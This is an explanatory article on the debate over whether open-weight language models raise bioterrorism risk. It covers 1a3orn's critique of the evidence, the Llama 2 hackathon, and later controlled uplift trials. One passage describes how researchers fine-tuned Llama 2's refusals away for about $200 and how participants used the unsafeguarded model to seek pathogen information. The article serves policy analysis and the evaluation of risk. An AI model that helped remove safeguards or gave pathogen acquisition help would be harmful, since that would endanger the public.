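# "Propaganda or Science": 1a3orn's 2023 critique of the claim that open AI models enable bioterrorism

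## What did the post argue, and whose evidence did it check?

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn published *Propaganda or Science*, an essay about AI and biological weapons, in early November 2023 on LessWrong, a forum used by many people who work on AI risk. Policy researchers were then warning that if companies let anyone download powerful language models, terrorists would find it easier to make a pathogen. 1a3orn traced the citations for that warning in one policy paper, found very little evidence behind them, and accused Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, of possibly funding advocacy presented as research.

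The essay doesn't give its author's real name, employer or scientific training. 1a3orn has a point of view, and predicts in the comments that any legal limits on open models would tighten over the years. But 1a3orn argues mostly by checking what other documents contain, so readers can test much of the argument without knowing who wrote it.

### Open weights and the debate in autumn 2023

Training a language model sets its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models on their own servers. Customers use these models through a website or programming interface, where the company can monitor use. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Most texts of 2023 call such models "open source". Outsiders can study these models and adapt them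 to their own needs without depending on a large company. They can also remove the safeguards, which are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. And they can add knowledge by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset.

1a3orn chose to check *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a policy paper by Seger, Dreksler and colleagues. It has 22 authors, many of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The paper argues that some models likely to appear in the near future may be too risky to release openly, at least at first. It also points out that an open release cannot be undone. A developer who discovers a dangerous flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it, and a malicious user has every reason not to.

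In July 2023, the month Meta released its open-weight model Llama 2, US senators from both parties proposed a bill to study whether generative and open-source AI could help people develop pathogens. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned Congress of the same danger that month. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which called for a government report on the risks and benefits of open frontier models and required companies to report how they protect their model weights. One commenter on *Propaganda or Science* took these steps as signs that the government was considering a ban. Whether to restrict open models was also a central question for the European Union's AI Act, according to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024).

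### Two tests for the argument

Before checking the citations, 1a3orn set out two conditions that a case for restricting open models would have to meet. Under the substitution principle, the model must give information that people cannot easily get elsewhere, such as from the web, textbooks or videos. Stopping a chatbot from explaining gunpowder is pointless when an encyclopedia, or even a novel, explains it. Under the blocker principle, lack of that information must be what stops people from making biological weapons. The main obstacle to making an atomic bomb is probably getting refined uranium, so governments can control uranium and leave physics textbooks alone. 1a3orn reasoned that if 99.9% of the difficulty of making a biological weapon comes from something other than knowledge, a model can remove only the other 0.1%.

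That last step is weaker than it seems. An attacker has to get through every stage, so the chances multiply. Suppose an attacker has a one in two chance of getting through the knowledge stage and a one in 10,000 chance of getting through all the others. A model that made the knowledge stage certain would double the overall chance of success, from one in 20,000 to one in 10,000, however hard the other stages remained. That chance is still very small, and whether the increase is tolerable depends on how bad a single success would be.

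On the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, freedomandutility (2023) shared the essay in *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* and agreed with its reading of the research. SammyDMartin replied there with a guess that current AI might raise an already unacceptable risk by something like 20%, which would still be unacceptable. Chris Leong, who admitted to having only skimmed the essay, objected to the substitution principle, arguing that small inconveniences deter people, so a model can make matters worse even when all the information is public. This seems right, and it changes the question from whether the information is available to how much effort the model saves. The way to find out is still to compare people who have a model with people who have only the web.

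1a3orn also argued that the risk should be weighed against the good that open models might do. The anthrax attacks of 2001 killed five people, and 1a3orn argued that if open AI sped up cures for several cancers, the benefit could outweigh even a hundred such attacks. Commenters thought anthrax was the wrong comparison, because biosecurity specialists worry about an agent that spreads from person to person and could kill millions or more. They added that a model good enough at biology to help cure cancer would probably help an attacker too. 1a3orn agreed that if open models substantially increased the risk of something like Covid, that would belong in a good argument for a ban, but had seen little evidence that future models would do so.

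### Following the footnotes

Biological weapons take up a small part of the policy paper. Seger and colleagues list five kinds of misuse, including influence operations, fraud and cyberattacks, and only about ten of their more than two hundred references concern biological or chemical weapons. But their executive summary lists these weapons first among the extreme risks. 1a3orn treated the references as a sample of the wider evidence on the subject.

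Some of the references were background. Two describe systems in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, plans and carries out chemistry using outside software. In one, human experts had designed 17 tools for the model, and 1a3orn doubted that anyone able to assemble such a system would need the language model to do harm. Another reference, *Biosecurity in the Age of AI*, is a chairperson's statement from a meeting that the organisation Helena convened. It relies on government documents and testimony, which show that people were worried but not that the worry was justified.

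The statements from AI companies are more relevant. Seger and colleagues write that GPT-4 could re-engineer known harmful biochemical compounds, and cite OpenAI's own safety report on the model. 1a3orn found only a remark there about compounds "publicly available online", which if anything suggests that the model added little to what was already on the web. A commenter who read the full passage thought it supported both 1a3orn's point and Seger and colleagues' wording. In another test, a GPT-4 user got the model to order a chemical, but the user had first connected it to a literature search, a chemical database, a purchasing check and a synthesis planner, and the product resembled a cancer drug.

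Anthropic's statement is the only item in the set that directly addresses the substitution principle. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information out of the company's models. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up a bad actor compared with internet access alone, that the effect was "likely small today", and that the risk might become real within two to three years. Amodei told Congress that some of the necessary knowledge can't be found on Google or in textbooks, and that current systems filled in some of the missing steps "incompletely and unreliably". 1a3orn called this the best evidence in the set and more than zero, but Anthropic had published none of the data, so outsiders couldn't tell how small the effect was or whether the experts had spent a comparable 150 hours looking for the same information on the web.

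Seger and colleagues quote the words "likely small today" in an early section of the policy paper. In their later paragraph on weapons, they omit this qualification and say only that testing of Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, "identified significant potential for biosecurity risks". Someone who read only that paragraph would get a stronger impression of the risk than Anthropic's text supports.

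The next reference, Sandbrink's 2023 essay *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, includes no experiments. It distinguishes language models, which may lower the barriers for people without expertise, from biological design tools, which are specialised systems that could increase the maximum possible harm. Sandbrink suggests that a chatbot might have corrected misunderstandings that held back past weapons programmes, such as that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The essay leaves open how much better chatbots are than search engines at teaching such things, and how much tacit knowledge (practical skill that is hard to put into words) matters. It describes the risks as still largely speculative. 1a3orn objected only to the essay's use as support. That objection goes a little far, because Seger and colleagues accurately cite Sandbrink for what future models "could" do, though the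 essay offers an argument and no data.

### The classroom study

The one remaining experiment, described in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023), was an exercise in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Students and instructors without graduate training in science split into three groups of three or four. Each group had an hour, one computer and a choice of chatbots, including GPT-4 and some open-source models, and tried to get the chatbots to help them plan a pandemic. The paper is based on what the groups reported at the end.

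The chatbots named four viruses that experts consider serious pandemic threats and described in general terms how someone might obtain them. They rarely refused. Soice and colleagues conclude that once scientists credibly identify a virus able to cause a pandemic, chatbots will put it within reach of many people, including some who have never trained in a laboratory. They also concede that chatbots could not yet guide a beginner to reliably cause a pandemic, mainly, they say, because the public literature contains little about which agents would work.

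To measure what a chatbot adds, which researchers call its uplift, a study must compare people using the web and a chatbot with similar people using the web alone. The classroom study by Soice and colleagues had no internet-only control group, so at best it shows how well students did with both. According to its methods section, students could use search engines on their own devices throughout the hour, and the paper doesn't show how much of what they found came from a chatbot and how much from a search. The students had also heard experts lecture on biological risk beforehand, so they knew more than an ordinary beginner would.

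1a3orn reported finding most of the alarming material in a handful of Google searches. This was a quick check by one person who already knew what to look for, and it does not replace a control group. The essay also overstates its case in saying that research of this kind was "always going to give the same result". The exercise would have given the opposite result if the chatbots had refused or answered with nonsense. But it could never have shown that chatbots work and add nothing to a search engine, which was the possibility at issue. Later trials did make comparisons, and one of them, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), reports large gains for novices who had a model.

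Soice and colleagues acknowledged in their methods section that their work was a "qualitative classroom exercise", not a rigorous set of experiments. They still wanted outside experts to evaluate every new model larger than GPT-3, which was released in 2020, before the public could use it. They also wanted developers to exclude the most dangerous publications from training data, which they estimated would remove under 1% of the biomedical literature. Their third proposal, universal screening of synthetic DNA orders, fits the blocker principle fairly well because it controls a material rather than information.

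Other organisations then cited the exercise without its caveats. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, used it to support an unqualified claim that AI will increase the number of people who could commit bioterrorism. Sandbrink and the Helena statement also cite it, so several of the policy paper's references lead back to the same one-hour classroom exercise. Another experiment, the hackathon study of October 2023, appeared while 1a3orn was writing and also lacked a control group.

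### Did the policy paper call for a ban?

1a3orn introduced the policy paper as an argument for banning powerful open-source models. A commenter, elifland, replied that it does not recommend banning current models, and the paper's text supports this. Seger and colleagues recommend risk assessments before release, safer alternatives to full release, shared standards, and government oversight "when stakes are sufficiently high", which might include liability, licensing or fines. In a footnote on page 31, they write that they do not claim existing models are too risky and make no predictions about the next generation. They describe their position as a plea to make these decisions with care.

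1a3orn conceded having paid too little attention to the distinction between current and future models, but replied that the paper itself does not keep to it. On page 8, the paper advises developers and policymakers that it is "prudent to assume" that the next generation could be capable enough to pose specific extreme risks, and that they should act now. 1a3orn argued that if the footnote is taken literally, the paper recommends only that nobody release a model whose risks outweigh its benefits, a truism that would not need pages of detailed proposals for standards bodies and regulators.

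The two passages don't strictly contradict each other, because someone can recommend a precaution without predicting that it will be needed. But another footnote supports 1a3orn's reading. Seger and colleagues write there that it is "prudent to expect" models of Anthropic's third safety level to begin to emerge in the near future. That level covers models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, so the footnote is very hard to distinguish from a prediction about the next generation. "Ban" is the wrong word for what the paper proposes, but 1a3orn was right that Seger and colleagues wanted rules in place for models they thought would arrive soon.

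The post charged that Seger and colleagues knew the question of substitution mattered but never argued it. Their paper mostly confirms this. Its section on attack and defence borrows a list of factors from earlier work by Shevlane and Dafoe. The first is "counterfactual possession", meaning how likely an attacker would be to get the knowledge without publication, which is the substitution principle under another name. Seger and colleagues apply it to software bugs, which attackers can often find for themselves, but never to biology, where the whole argument about chatbots depends on it.

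1a3orn justified the choice of paper by saying that many people in AI policy had praised it. A commenter pointed out that the four people in question were all coauthors, but thought the paper was probably an acceptable sample anyway. One of the four then wrote that they had not praised the paper in that way, but had said they were pleased to contribute and complimented the lead author. This coauthor still accepted the post's criticisms of the quality of the biorisk literature the paper cited and of how strongly the paper had put its case. Another commenter agreed that the field's research looked biased but rejected the charge that the paper "vastly misrepresents" the evidence, and thought its sentences about GPT-4 and Claude 2 were only a bit misleading. The paper's wording fits this milder judgment better.

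### The charge against the funder

1a3orn ended the essay by listing grants from Open Philanthropy, which is part of the effective altruism movement, to organisations and people along the chain of citations.

| Recipient | Connection to the citations | Grants, according to 1a3orn |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Published the policy paper | At least $5 million |
| Center for AI Safety | Cited the classroom study | At least $4 million |
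| SecureBio | Employer of two authors of the classroom study | About $1.4 million |
| Helena | Convened the meeting behind *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* | $500,000 |
| Jonas Sandbrink | Wrote the essay on language models and design tools | $77,000 |

These sums total about $11 million, whereas the essay says "at least tens of millions". 1a3orn offered two hypotheses to explain the pattern. The first is that Open Philanthropy sincerely wanted to know whether open models were dangerous, the studies happened to lack control groups, and policy papers then overstated the findings. The second is that Open Philanthropy wanted and got science just good enough to cite in a footnote for a conclusion already chosen. 1a3orn allowed that the truth might lie between the two, and later accepted a commenter's reworking of the first hypothesis as a reasonable middle position, "with less intentionality".

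A commenter who had worked for eighteen months at a research organisation that received Open Philanthropy money could recall only one project that the funder had suggested, and guessed that it had not asked anyone to study open models and biology. Someone at SecureBio said that specialists often hold evidence they consider an information hazard (true information that could cause harm if published), so their public papers show less evidence than they have. 1a3orn replied that people who want laws passed on the basis of secret evidence must be beyond reproach in everything they do publish, and should pay critics to work with them. Another commenter said that AI researchers had taken the headline results on trust because biology was outside their field. On the Effective Altruism Forum, denyeverywhere thought that the charge against Open Philanthropy, which freedomandutility's post had not mentioned,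 mattered more than the science, because either poor oversight or deliberate propaganda would make the funder unworthy of the movement's support.

The most concrete reply was that Open Philanthropy had funded sceptics too. A commenter cited a paper by Montague, posted in 2023 on the philosophy of science repository PhilSci-Archive. By the commenter's account, Open Philanthropy funded the paper, in which Montague argued that AI is not an important contributor to biological risk. The commenter believed that 1a3orn had overlooked it. But the essay's blocker principle relies on a paper with a similar message, in which a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford argued that the long cycle of developing a weapon is a far greater obstacle than basic knowledge. The two may well be the same paper, though their similar arguments don't prove it. The reply holds either way, because Open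 Philanthropy also funded the institute, as another commenter noted.

This reply is limited, however. If grantees choose their own topics, the funder deserves no more credit for the sceptical paper than blame for the weak ones, and 1a3orn's complaint was partly that nobody on LessWrong, on the Effective Altruism Forum or at the institute had mentioned the sceptical paper. The grants do not establish intent either, because a funder that supports much of a small field will have funded much of its literature, good and bad, whatever results it hopes for. Grant proposals, or a case in which someone lost funding over an unwelcome result, could help distinguish the two hypotheses, but neither 1a3orn nor the commenters produced such evidence.

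## What did the Llama 2 hackathon show, and what could it not show?

The hackathon study of late October 2023 addressed the question of open weights more directly than the classroom study had, because Anjali Gopal and colleagues removed the safeguards from an open model, Llama 2. They then asked volunteers to plan a biological attack with the altered model. Several of the researchers worked at SecureBio, and Open Philanthropy funded the study. Like the classroom study, it had no internet-only control group. People argued for days about how much that omission mattered, both in the comments on *Propaganda or Science* and in other threads on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum.

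### The experiment

Seventeen people took part, for one to three hours each. 1a3orn mistakenly describes them as having college-level to graduate-level knowledge of biology, but some were complete non-experts. The researchers told them to find out how to obtain and release the reconstructed 1918 pandemic influenza virus, and to make their pretended bad intentions as plain as possible. Participants typed their questions into two versions of Llama-2-70B side by side. One was the standard model. The researchers had fine-tuned the other to stop refusing and had also trained it on virology papers. Participants could use either model's answer to frame their next question, and they could search the web for papers and other material that a chatbot can't supply.

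Before the event, the researchers used published sources to map several feasible routes to obtaining the virus and listed the key information for each step. They scored the chat logs against this checklist. They kept it private for obvious reasons, so outsiders can't judge how hard the items were to find, or how much a participant who found most of them would still have lacked.

The standard model usually refused malicious requests, and the altered one usually answered them. Eleven of the 17 participants followed the instructions closely. Nobody obtained a complete plan, though one person came close. The altered model often invented facts and references, and participants lost a lot of time to these errors.

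When participants missed an important item, the researchers questioned the altered model themselves to see whether it could have supplied that item. They reported that the model could guide a user along the easiest route in 30 minutes, provided the user could "recognize and ignore inaccurate responses". A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that anyone who can reliably spot the wrong answers is already something of an expert. The critic was right about this part of the study, because it shows what a knowledgeable person could get out of the model and is a poor guide to what a beginner could.

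The study's cost comparison does not depend on the hackathon's participants. Gopal and colleagues put the cost of training Llama-2-70B at about $5 million and the cost of the fine-tuning that removes its safeguards at about $200. The extra virology training cost them about $20. So once a company has published a model's weights, someone can remove its safeguards for a few hundred dollars.

### Two claims in one paper

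Jeff Kaufman, who worked at SecureBio but not on the study, published a personal response, *Public Weights?*, on 1 November 2023. He liked much of the paper but thought it was unclear which of two claims it was making. One is that publishing a model's weights is dangerous because others can then easily remove its safeguards. The other is that current models, without their safeguards, already help people get the key information for causing a pandemic.

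Kaufman was right that the paper demonstrated the claim about safeguards pretty well. Given the same malicious questions, the standard model mostly refused and the other copy mostly answered. Web access doesn't affect that result. Kaufman noted that the researchers didn't need a hackathon to show this, since they could have asked the model the questions themselves.

The claim that the chatbots helped does need an internet-only group, for the same reason as in the classroom study. All the participants had web search as well as the chatbots, so even if someone had produced a complete plan, we couldn't tell which of the two it came from. The checklist shows that specialists can assemble the information from public sources, but not how far a non-expert would get in an afternoon of searching. A control group scored against the same list would have given only a rough idea. Splitting 17 people into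 two groups leaves eight or nine in each, so if one person in one group nearly succeeded and nobody in the other did, chance could easily explain the difference.

Gopal conceded most of this in the comments on *Propaganda or Science*. The team had discussed a search-engine control beforehand and decided against it "for various reasons". Gopal agreed that a control would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and that without one the paper does not support the assumption that current open models significantly increase the risk from non-experts. The team was considering adding a control group after the study, which was still possible because the paper had left out most of the details. Gopal said any bias from the delay would not favour an alarming result.

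People who knew the subject disagreed about what such a group would find. Kaufman guessed that participants without a language model would do quite a bit worse. Another LessWrong commenter, who had used Llama 2 and found it full of errors, expected people with a search engine to do better than people with the model. Kaufman opened a market on the question on Manifold, where people bet play money on future events, and *Public Weights?* reports a price of 17% for Kaufman's side on 1 November. This is weak evidence, since the price reflects the bets of whoever happened to trade.

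It is unclear how the market resolved or whether the team ran the follow-up. The team seems to have published none by the time another SecureBio employee posted a later Manifold question, *By the end of June 2025, will closed-source LLMs increase access*. The employee's summary of the evidence cites two exercises from early 2024, one by the research organisation RAND and one by OpenAI, but no new trial from SecureBio.

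### What changed in the second version

Gopal and colleagues posted a second version of the paper on 1 November, while people were arguing about it, and added the word "future" before "large language models" in the title. They also softened a policy claim. They had first called avoiding the release of weights "the only way" to prevent a future in which people abuse AI to cause mass harm, but now called it necessary but not sufficient. This change is smaller than it looks, because under either wording no developer should release the weights of a sufficiently capable model.

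The emphasis on future models wasn't entirely new either, since the first version already said that current models "arguably have not yet crossed the threshold" at which open access does more harm than good. A coauthor said on the Effective Altruism Forum that readers' reactions had shown the team it hadn't distinguished clearly enough between current and future models. The team itself may have caused some of the confusion. According to one commenter on 1a3orn's post, an author of the study had claimed that same week that the release of Llama 2 had harmed everyone on Earth.

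1a3orn complained about a different edit. Critics had objected that Gopal and colleagues trained the model on openly available virology papers and then blamed it for what it said about virology. 1a3orn wrote that nobody blames a search tool for the contents of the papers it searches. In the second version, the researchers stated that the virology training had made little difference. They reported no experiment to support this claim, and 1a3orn accused them of adding it to escape a criticism without saying how they knew it was true.

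A coauthor replied that the team had compared the altered model with the standard one after getting round its refusals, and found that the virology training had not appreciably increased how much of the route the model revealed. This surprised the researchers, who had included the training because they expected real attackers to try it. The coauthor said the comparison was not yet in the manuscript but would go into a further revision. The statement therefore had some basis, but 1a3orn was right that readers of the second version could not check it.

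1a3orn mischievously concluded from the edit that if training on virology papers adds so little, a developer who leaves virology out of a model from the start can safely publish it. This doesn't quite follow. Llama 2 may have gained little from the papers because it had already learned much of the same material in its original training. A model that had never seen such material might gain a lot more.

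### A search engine or a tutor?

Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection that all this information is on the web anyway. They argued in the paper that models help people grasp unfamiliar subjects quickly and judge whether an idea is feasible, and that people are more likely to attempt what looks easy. They said they were not claiming that models provide otherwise unattainable information.

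1a3orn answered with a thought experiment. Suppose nobody had invented effective web search until 2020. Worried biologists could then have written the same paragraph with "Google search" in place of "LLMs", conceding that everything was already in print but warning that search saved people from having to go through journals. Most readers would not have concluded that Google should be illegal. 1a3orn also asked what the hackathon was for if the real argument concerned future models, since that argument needed reasons to expect those models to be dangerous, and an experiment on Llama 2 supplied few. Gopal called this "not an unreasonable criticism" and said the team had run the event partly because policy audiences often don't see how a model could assist a non-expert.

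The Google analogy shows that making information easier to find is not enough to justify a ban, but it is weaker support for the claim that open models are as harmless as search engines. A coauthor pointed out that search companies routinely remove some results, such as leaked personal information. A commenter on 1a3orn's post added that Google could also filter dangerous biology, whereas nobody can filter a model that strangers have already downloaded.

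Gopal's main reply was that 1a3orn had misunderstood why models are useful. Gopal described them as "basically cheap domain experts" that can explain a concept, an experimental design or an analysis to someone who is stuck. Kaufman made the same point in *Public Weights?*, arguing that the relevant information is scattered and hard for most people to put together, and that an experienced virologist willing to answer any question would change that. Gopal also asked whether sceptics would bet that language models will have roughly no effect on drug development or general biology over the next three to ten years and, if not, what makes weapons different.

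1a3orn did not take the bet, replying that language models might speed up laboratory work generically, as Excel does, and that making all laboratory work 40% faster, including terrorists', would probably be good for the world. 1a3orn thought specialised biology models were much likelier to produce breakthroughs. In this reply, 1a3orn concedes that models may help an attacker, and the disagreement becomes whether the rest of society gains more. Another commenter, who favoured open models, argued similarly that AI will surely be of some use for making weapons, as paper and electric light are, and that the telling evidence would be that it helps weapon-makers more than people in general. The problem with both replies is that speeding up everyone's work equally need not benefit everyone equally. A vaccine has to reach most of a population, while an attacker who releases a contagious virus may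 need to succeed only once.

Gopal and a commenter with a degree in molecular biology disagreed about whether a tutor would remove a real obstacle. The commenter thought that the barriers were mostly practical, and that anyone able to follow a model's increasingly complex instructions could find the same information elsewhere. Gopal thought a tutor was useful for just this practical work, and recalled being new to a laboratory and asking senior students the sort of question that a model can now answer. Active Site, a nonprofit, later tested novices in a laboratory with and without language models. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the models helped less than most forecasters had expected.

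Elsewhere on LessWrong, 1a3orn granted part of the tutor argument. Compared with a search engine alone, a model without safeguards might make a real difference to a beginner's first rough plan. But real attackers also have textbooks, recorded lectures, courses, hired help and closed models that will teach ordinary biology. Compared with all of these, the extra help seemed tiny to 1a3orn, perhaps the first five hours of a 5,000-hour project. Kaufman acknowledged that a hackathon control group could not settle this, because its members could not take a biology course in an afternoon.

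A reader of Kaufman's post argued that small inconveniences could deter attackers by making them fear being noticed. An attacker who hires an expert or joins a course risks arousing suspicion, and one who questions a company's chatbot may worry that the company is watching. Someone with a model on their own computer can try as many times as they like unobserved. If the fear of being noticed does deter attackers, open weights could increase the danger even when they provide no new information.

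1a3orn thought that an attacker could avoid suspicion even with a closed model by asking it innocent questions. 1a3orn estimated that more than 80% of the relevant laboratory questions can be asked innocently, and thought that a terrorist not smart enough to rephrase them is unlikely to succeed with any model's help. This argument is strong for people who already know what to ask, but weaker for the beginners Gopal had in mind, because splitting a project into harmless-looking questions takes some understanding of the project.

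### Evidence too dangerous to publish

Kaufman, a commenter from SecureBio, told 1a3orn that biosecurity specialists hold evidence they won't publish. Kaufman's example was the 1918 virus, which was also the hackathon's subject. If someone published a realistic way for non-experts to make the virus, someone would be more likely to try. Kaufman admitted that this secrecy creates a very difficult situation, because if a specialist misreads a secret example, nobody outside can point out the mistake.

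1a3orn replied that asking for laws based on secret evidence is extraordinary in a democracy. Kaufman doubted that it was extraordinary in security matters. Laws on spying and nuclear secrets often rest on what intelligence agencies know. Another commenter replied that governments can also invent secret evidence, citing Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. Kaufman still welcomed 1a3orn's suggestion that biosecurity organisations should pay critics to work with them.

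Kaufman then laid out the case for regulation, starting with the premise that models without safeguards will soon pass both of 1a3orn's tests, if they don't already. Safeguards may keep finished models from giving dangerous help, but anyone can remove the safeguards if the weights are public. Making developers liable would give them a reason to invent safeguards that can't be removed and to estimate the danger carefully before publishing. Kaufman thought that only the premise about what models can do depended on hazardous information, and that researchers could safely make progress even on that one with more thorough evaluations than the hackathon.

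The hackathon supports Kaufman on this last point. The researchers published scores while withholding the checklist, and they could have done the same for a control group. Information hazards explain why the paper is vague about the virus, but not why it lacks this comparison.

### Insurance or a ban?

1a3orn's post treats the hackathon paper as part of a case for criminalising open models. Readers corrected this in the comments. Gopal and colleagues proposed liability and compulsory insurance in response to what they saw as a gap in the European Union's draft AI Act. If a terrorist caused a pandemic with the help of an altered model, the draft would probably have made the person who altered it liable, but not the company that trained and released the original. That person might be anonymous and would hardly be able to pay.

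They modeled their remedy on nuclear power, where a plant's owner pays for any damage the plant causes, regardless of fault. A developer who released a model's weights, or failed to protect them from thieves and disloyal staff, would be liable for any catastrophe to which the model contributed, no matter who carried it out. Lawmakers would define a catastrophe by a threshold of deaths or economic damage, and could cap the total liability. Developers would have to insure themselves against these claims. The premium would rise with the model's assessed biological capabilities, and would be zero for a model with no feasible path to catastrophe.

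Releasing a model would stay legal under the proposal, but it includes "severe criminal penalties" for going without insurance, so releasing a model that no insurer would cover would be a crime.

1a3orn replied to Gopal that this is effectively a ban, though it sounds milder. If the government had required catastrophe insurance for open-source software in 1995, 1a3orn argued, developers would have released almost none of it and there would be no open-source industry today. The comparison is unfair to the proposal in one way, since nearly all the software of 1995 could not have caused mass death and would have qualified for free cover. But someone has to establish that a model can't cause mass death, and the hackathon shows how hard that is. An insurer reading the study would have learned that anyone could cheaply remove Llama 2's safeguards, but almost nothing about how much this raised the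 chance of a pandemic. Insurers who can't estimate a risk tend to charge a great deal or refuse cover, and either would stop a university group or small company from releasing a model. For capable models, 1a3orn's prediction seems about right unless someone first produces the measurements that the hackathon lacked.

The proposal also covered only weights that had left the developer's control. 1a3orn pointed out to Gopal that it would not stop a closed model from answering the innocent-sounding laboratory questions Gopal had used to illustrate a tutor's value. Gopal favoured additional measures for closed models, such as checking who the customers are and having the models refuse to explain how to manipulate potential pandemic viruses. These measures might catch a careless attacker, but the models could still teach ordinary biology, and 1a3orn argued that most of the help comes from that teaching.

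## Have controlled studies since found that AI models help?

Within three months of 1a3orn's post, two organisations published trials with the internet-only group that the classroom and hackathon studies had lacked. Neither found a clear benefit from the models of 2023. Later trials have found benefits in work done on paper or on a computer. In the largest laboratory trial, novices with models were no more likely to finish the work than novices without them, but too few people finished to rule out a large difference.

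### The first comparisons

For RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked twelve teams of three to plan an attack in one of four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model. The report identifies the two models only as A and B. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per person. Eight specialists in biology or security then scored each plan from 1 to 9.

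The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with a model 3.30. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). The specialists judged none of the plans satisfactory.

This tested the substitution principle directly, but twelve teams are too few to show much. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. Who was on a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had a model. Mouton and colleagues gave a model to three extra teams in one scenario. Two knew little about biology or language models and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was skilled at getting round safeguards and scored 5.24, the best of all fifteen, though only four specialists graded its plan, and they skipped the group discussion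 that had lowered the other scores. Mouton and colleagues attributed the biological part of its success to diligent reading of published research, not to the model.

Before the results came out, 1a3orn objected to the study's design in the comments on *Propaganda or Science*. 1a3orn called the ban on printed books unrealistic, because companies probably train their models on textbooks, which would give teams with a model a substitute. But this would have favoured those teams, and they did no better, so the objection makes the result slightly more convincing. 1a3orn also found the blinding unclear, and pointed out that RAND's president sat on the trust that oversees Anthropic and that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $15 million. If those ties created pressure for an alarming result, the study did not produce one, which counts against 1a3orn's claim that research funded by Open Philanthropy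 would always reach the same conclusion.

RAND's teams also used models with their safeguards in place, a weakness that matters more for open weights. Model A refused so many questions that one team "defaulted to using Google instead". A commenter on the LessWrong post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks* noted that the result is therefore better evidence about closed models than about open-weight ones.

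OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes the second trial, which dealt with part of this problem. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people with at least one university course in biology. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The biologists given GPT-4 had a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone answered five written questions covering different stages of making a weapon, and the graders did not know who had used the model.

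With GPT-4, the biologists' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift", and acknowledged that with 100 participants it could have detected only very large effects. The students' smaller gain is hard to interpret because they used a version with safeguards. The search records also showed that participants found detailed protocols online more easily than OpenAI had expected, which gives some support to the substitution principle.

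Neither trial tested the blocker principle, because nobody had to carry out a plan. Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND had therefore overstated its result when it announced that language models do not increase the risk of an attack. RAND did offer some indirect evidence about other barriers. Of the 209,706 terrorist attacks in one database covering fifty years, only 36 involved a biological weapon. This could be because such weapons are very hard to make or because few terrorists want them.

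In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the evidence and counted three studies that had compared a model with the internet. They wrote that all three found no significant increase in risk. This slightly oversimplifies the third study, Anthropic's test of its Claude 3 model, for which the company reported "minor uplift" without giving enough detail for anyone to judge its significance. All three studies also involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific. But Peppin and colleagues correctly noted that nobody had yet measured how better access to information affects the later, physical stages of an attack.

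### Anthropic's trials and its stricter protections

Anthropic has since published several trials in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In one from 2025, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), the control group had basic internet resources, the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

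After this and other tests, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, belonged at the company's third safety level, which Seger and colleagues had expected models to reach soon. It therefore released the model with the protections for that level (*System card*, 2025). About two years earlier, Anthropic had warned that the risk might become real in two to three years. The release only partly confirms that forecast, because the company acted on a danger it couldn't exclude, which is a lower standard than the one 1a3orn wanted for legislation.

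The clearest positive result came in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a virus. The virus was difficult to make, but the method was already in the scientific literature. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible errors, any one of which would have made the procedure fail. Twelve people using Mythos Preview without safeguards averaged 4.3 errors, and ten using the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Six people with only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group, averaging 11.6 errors according to an unsigned wiki page, jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*.

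This is the kind of comparison 1a3orn had asked for, and on this task the internet was a poor substitute for the model. The control group was very small, but a gap of around seven errors is hard to dismiss. Nobody wrote a protocol that would have worked, however. The best had two fatal errors, and Anthropic had said beforehand that it would consider an average below 1.8 notable. The participants were trained biologists, so the result does not show how much a model would help a beginner, and Anthropic stressed that even a perfect protocol would be difficult to carry out.

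Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known weapons. The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. Anthropic was unsure whether its Mythos Preview model had reached the lower threshold, but protected it as if it had. Experts who tested the model typically said it saved them meaningful time, and none compared it to a world-leading specialist.

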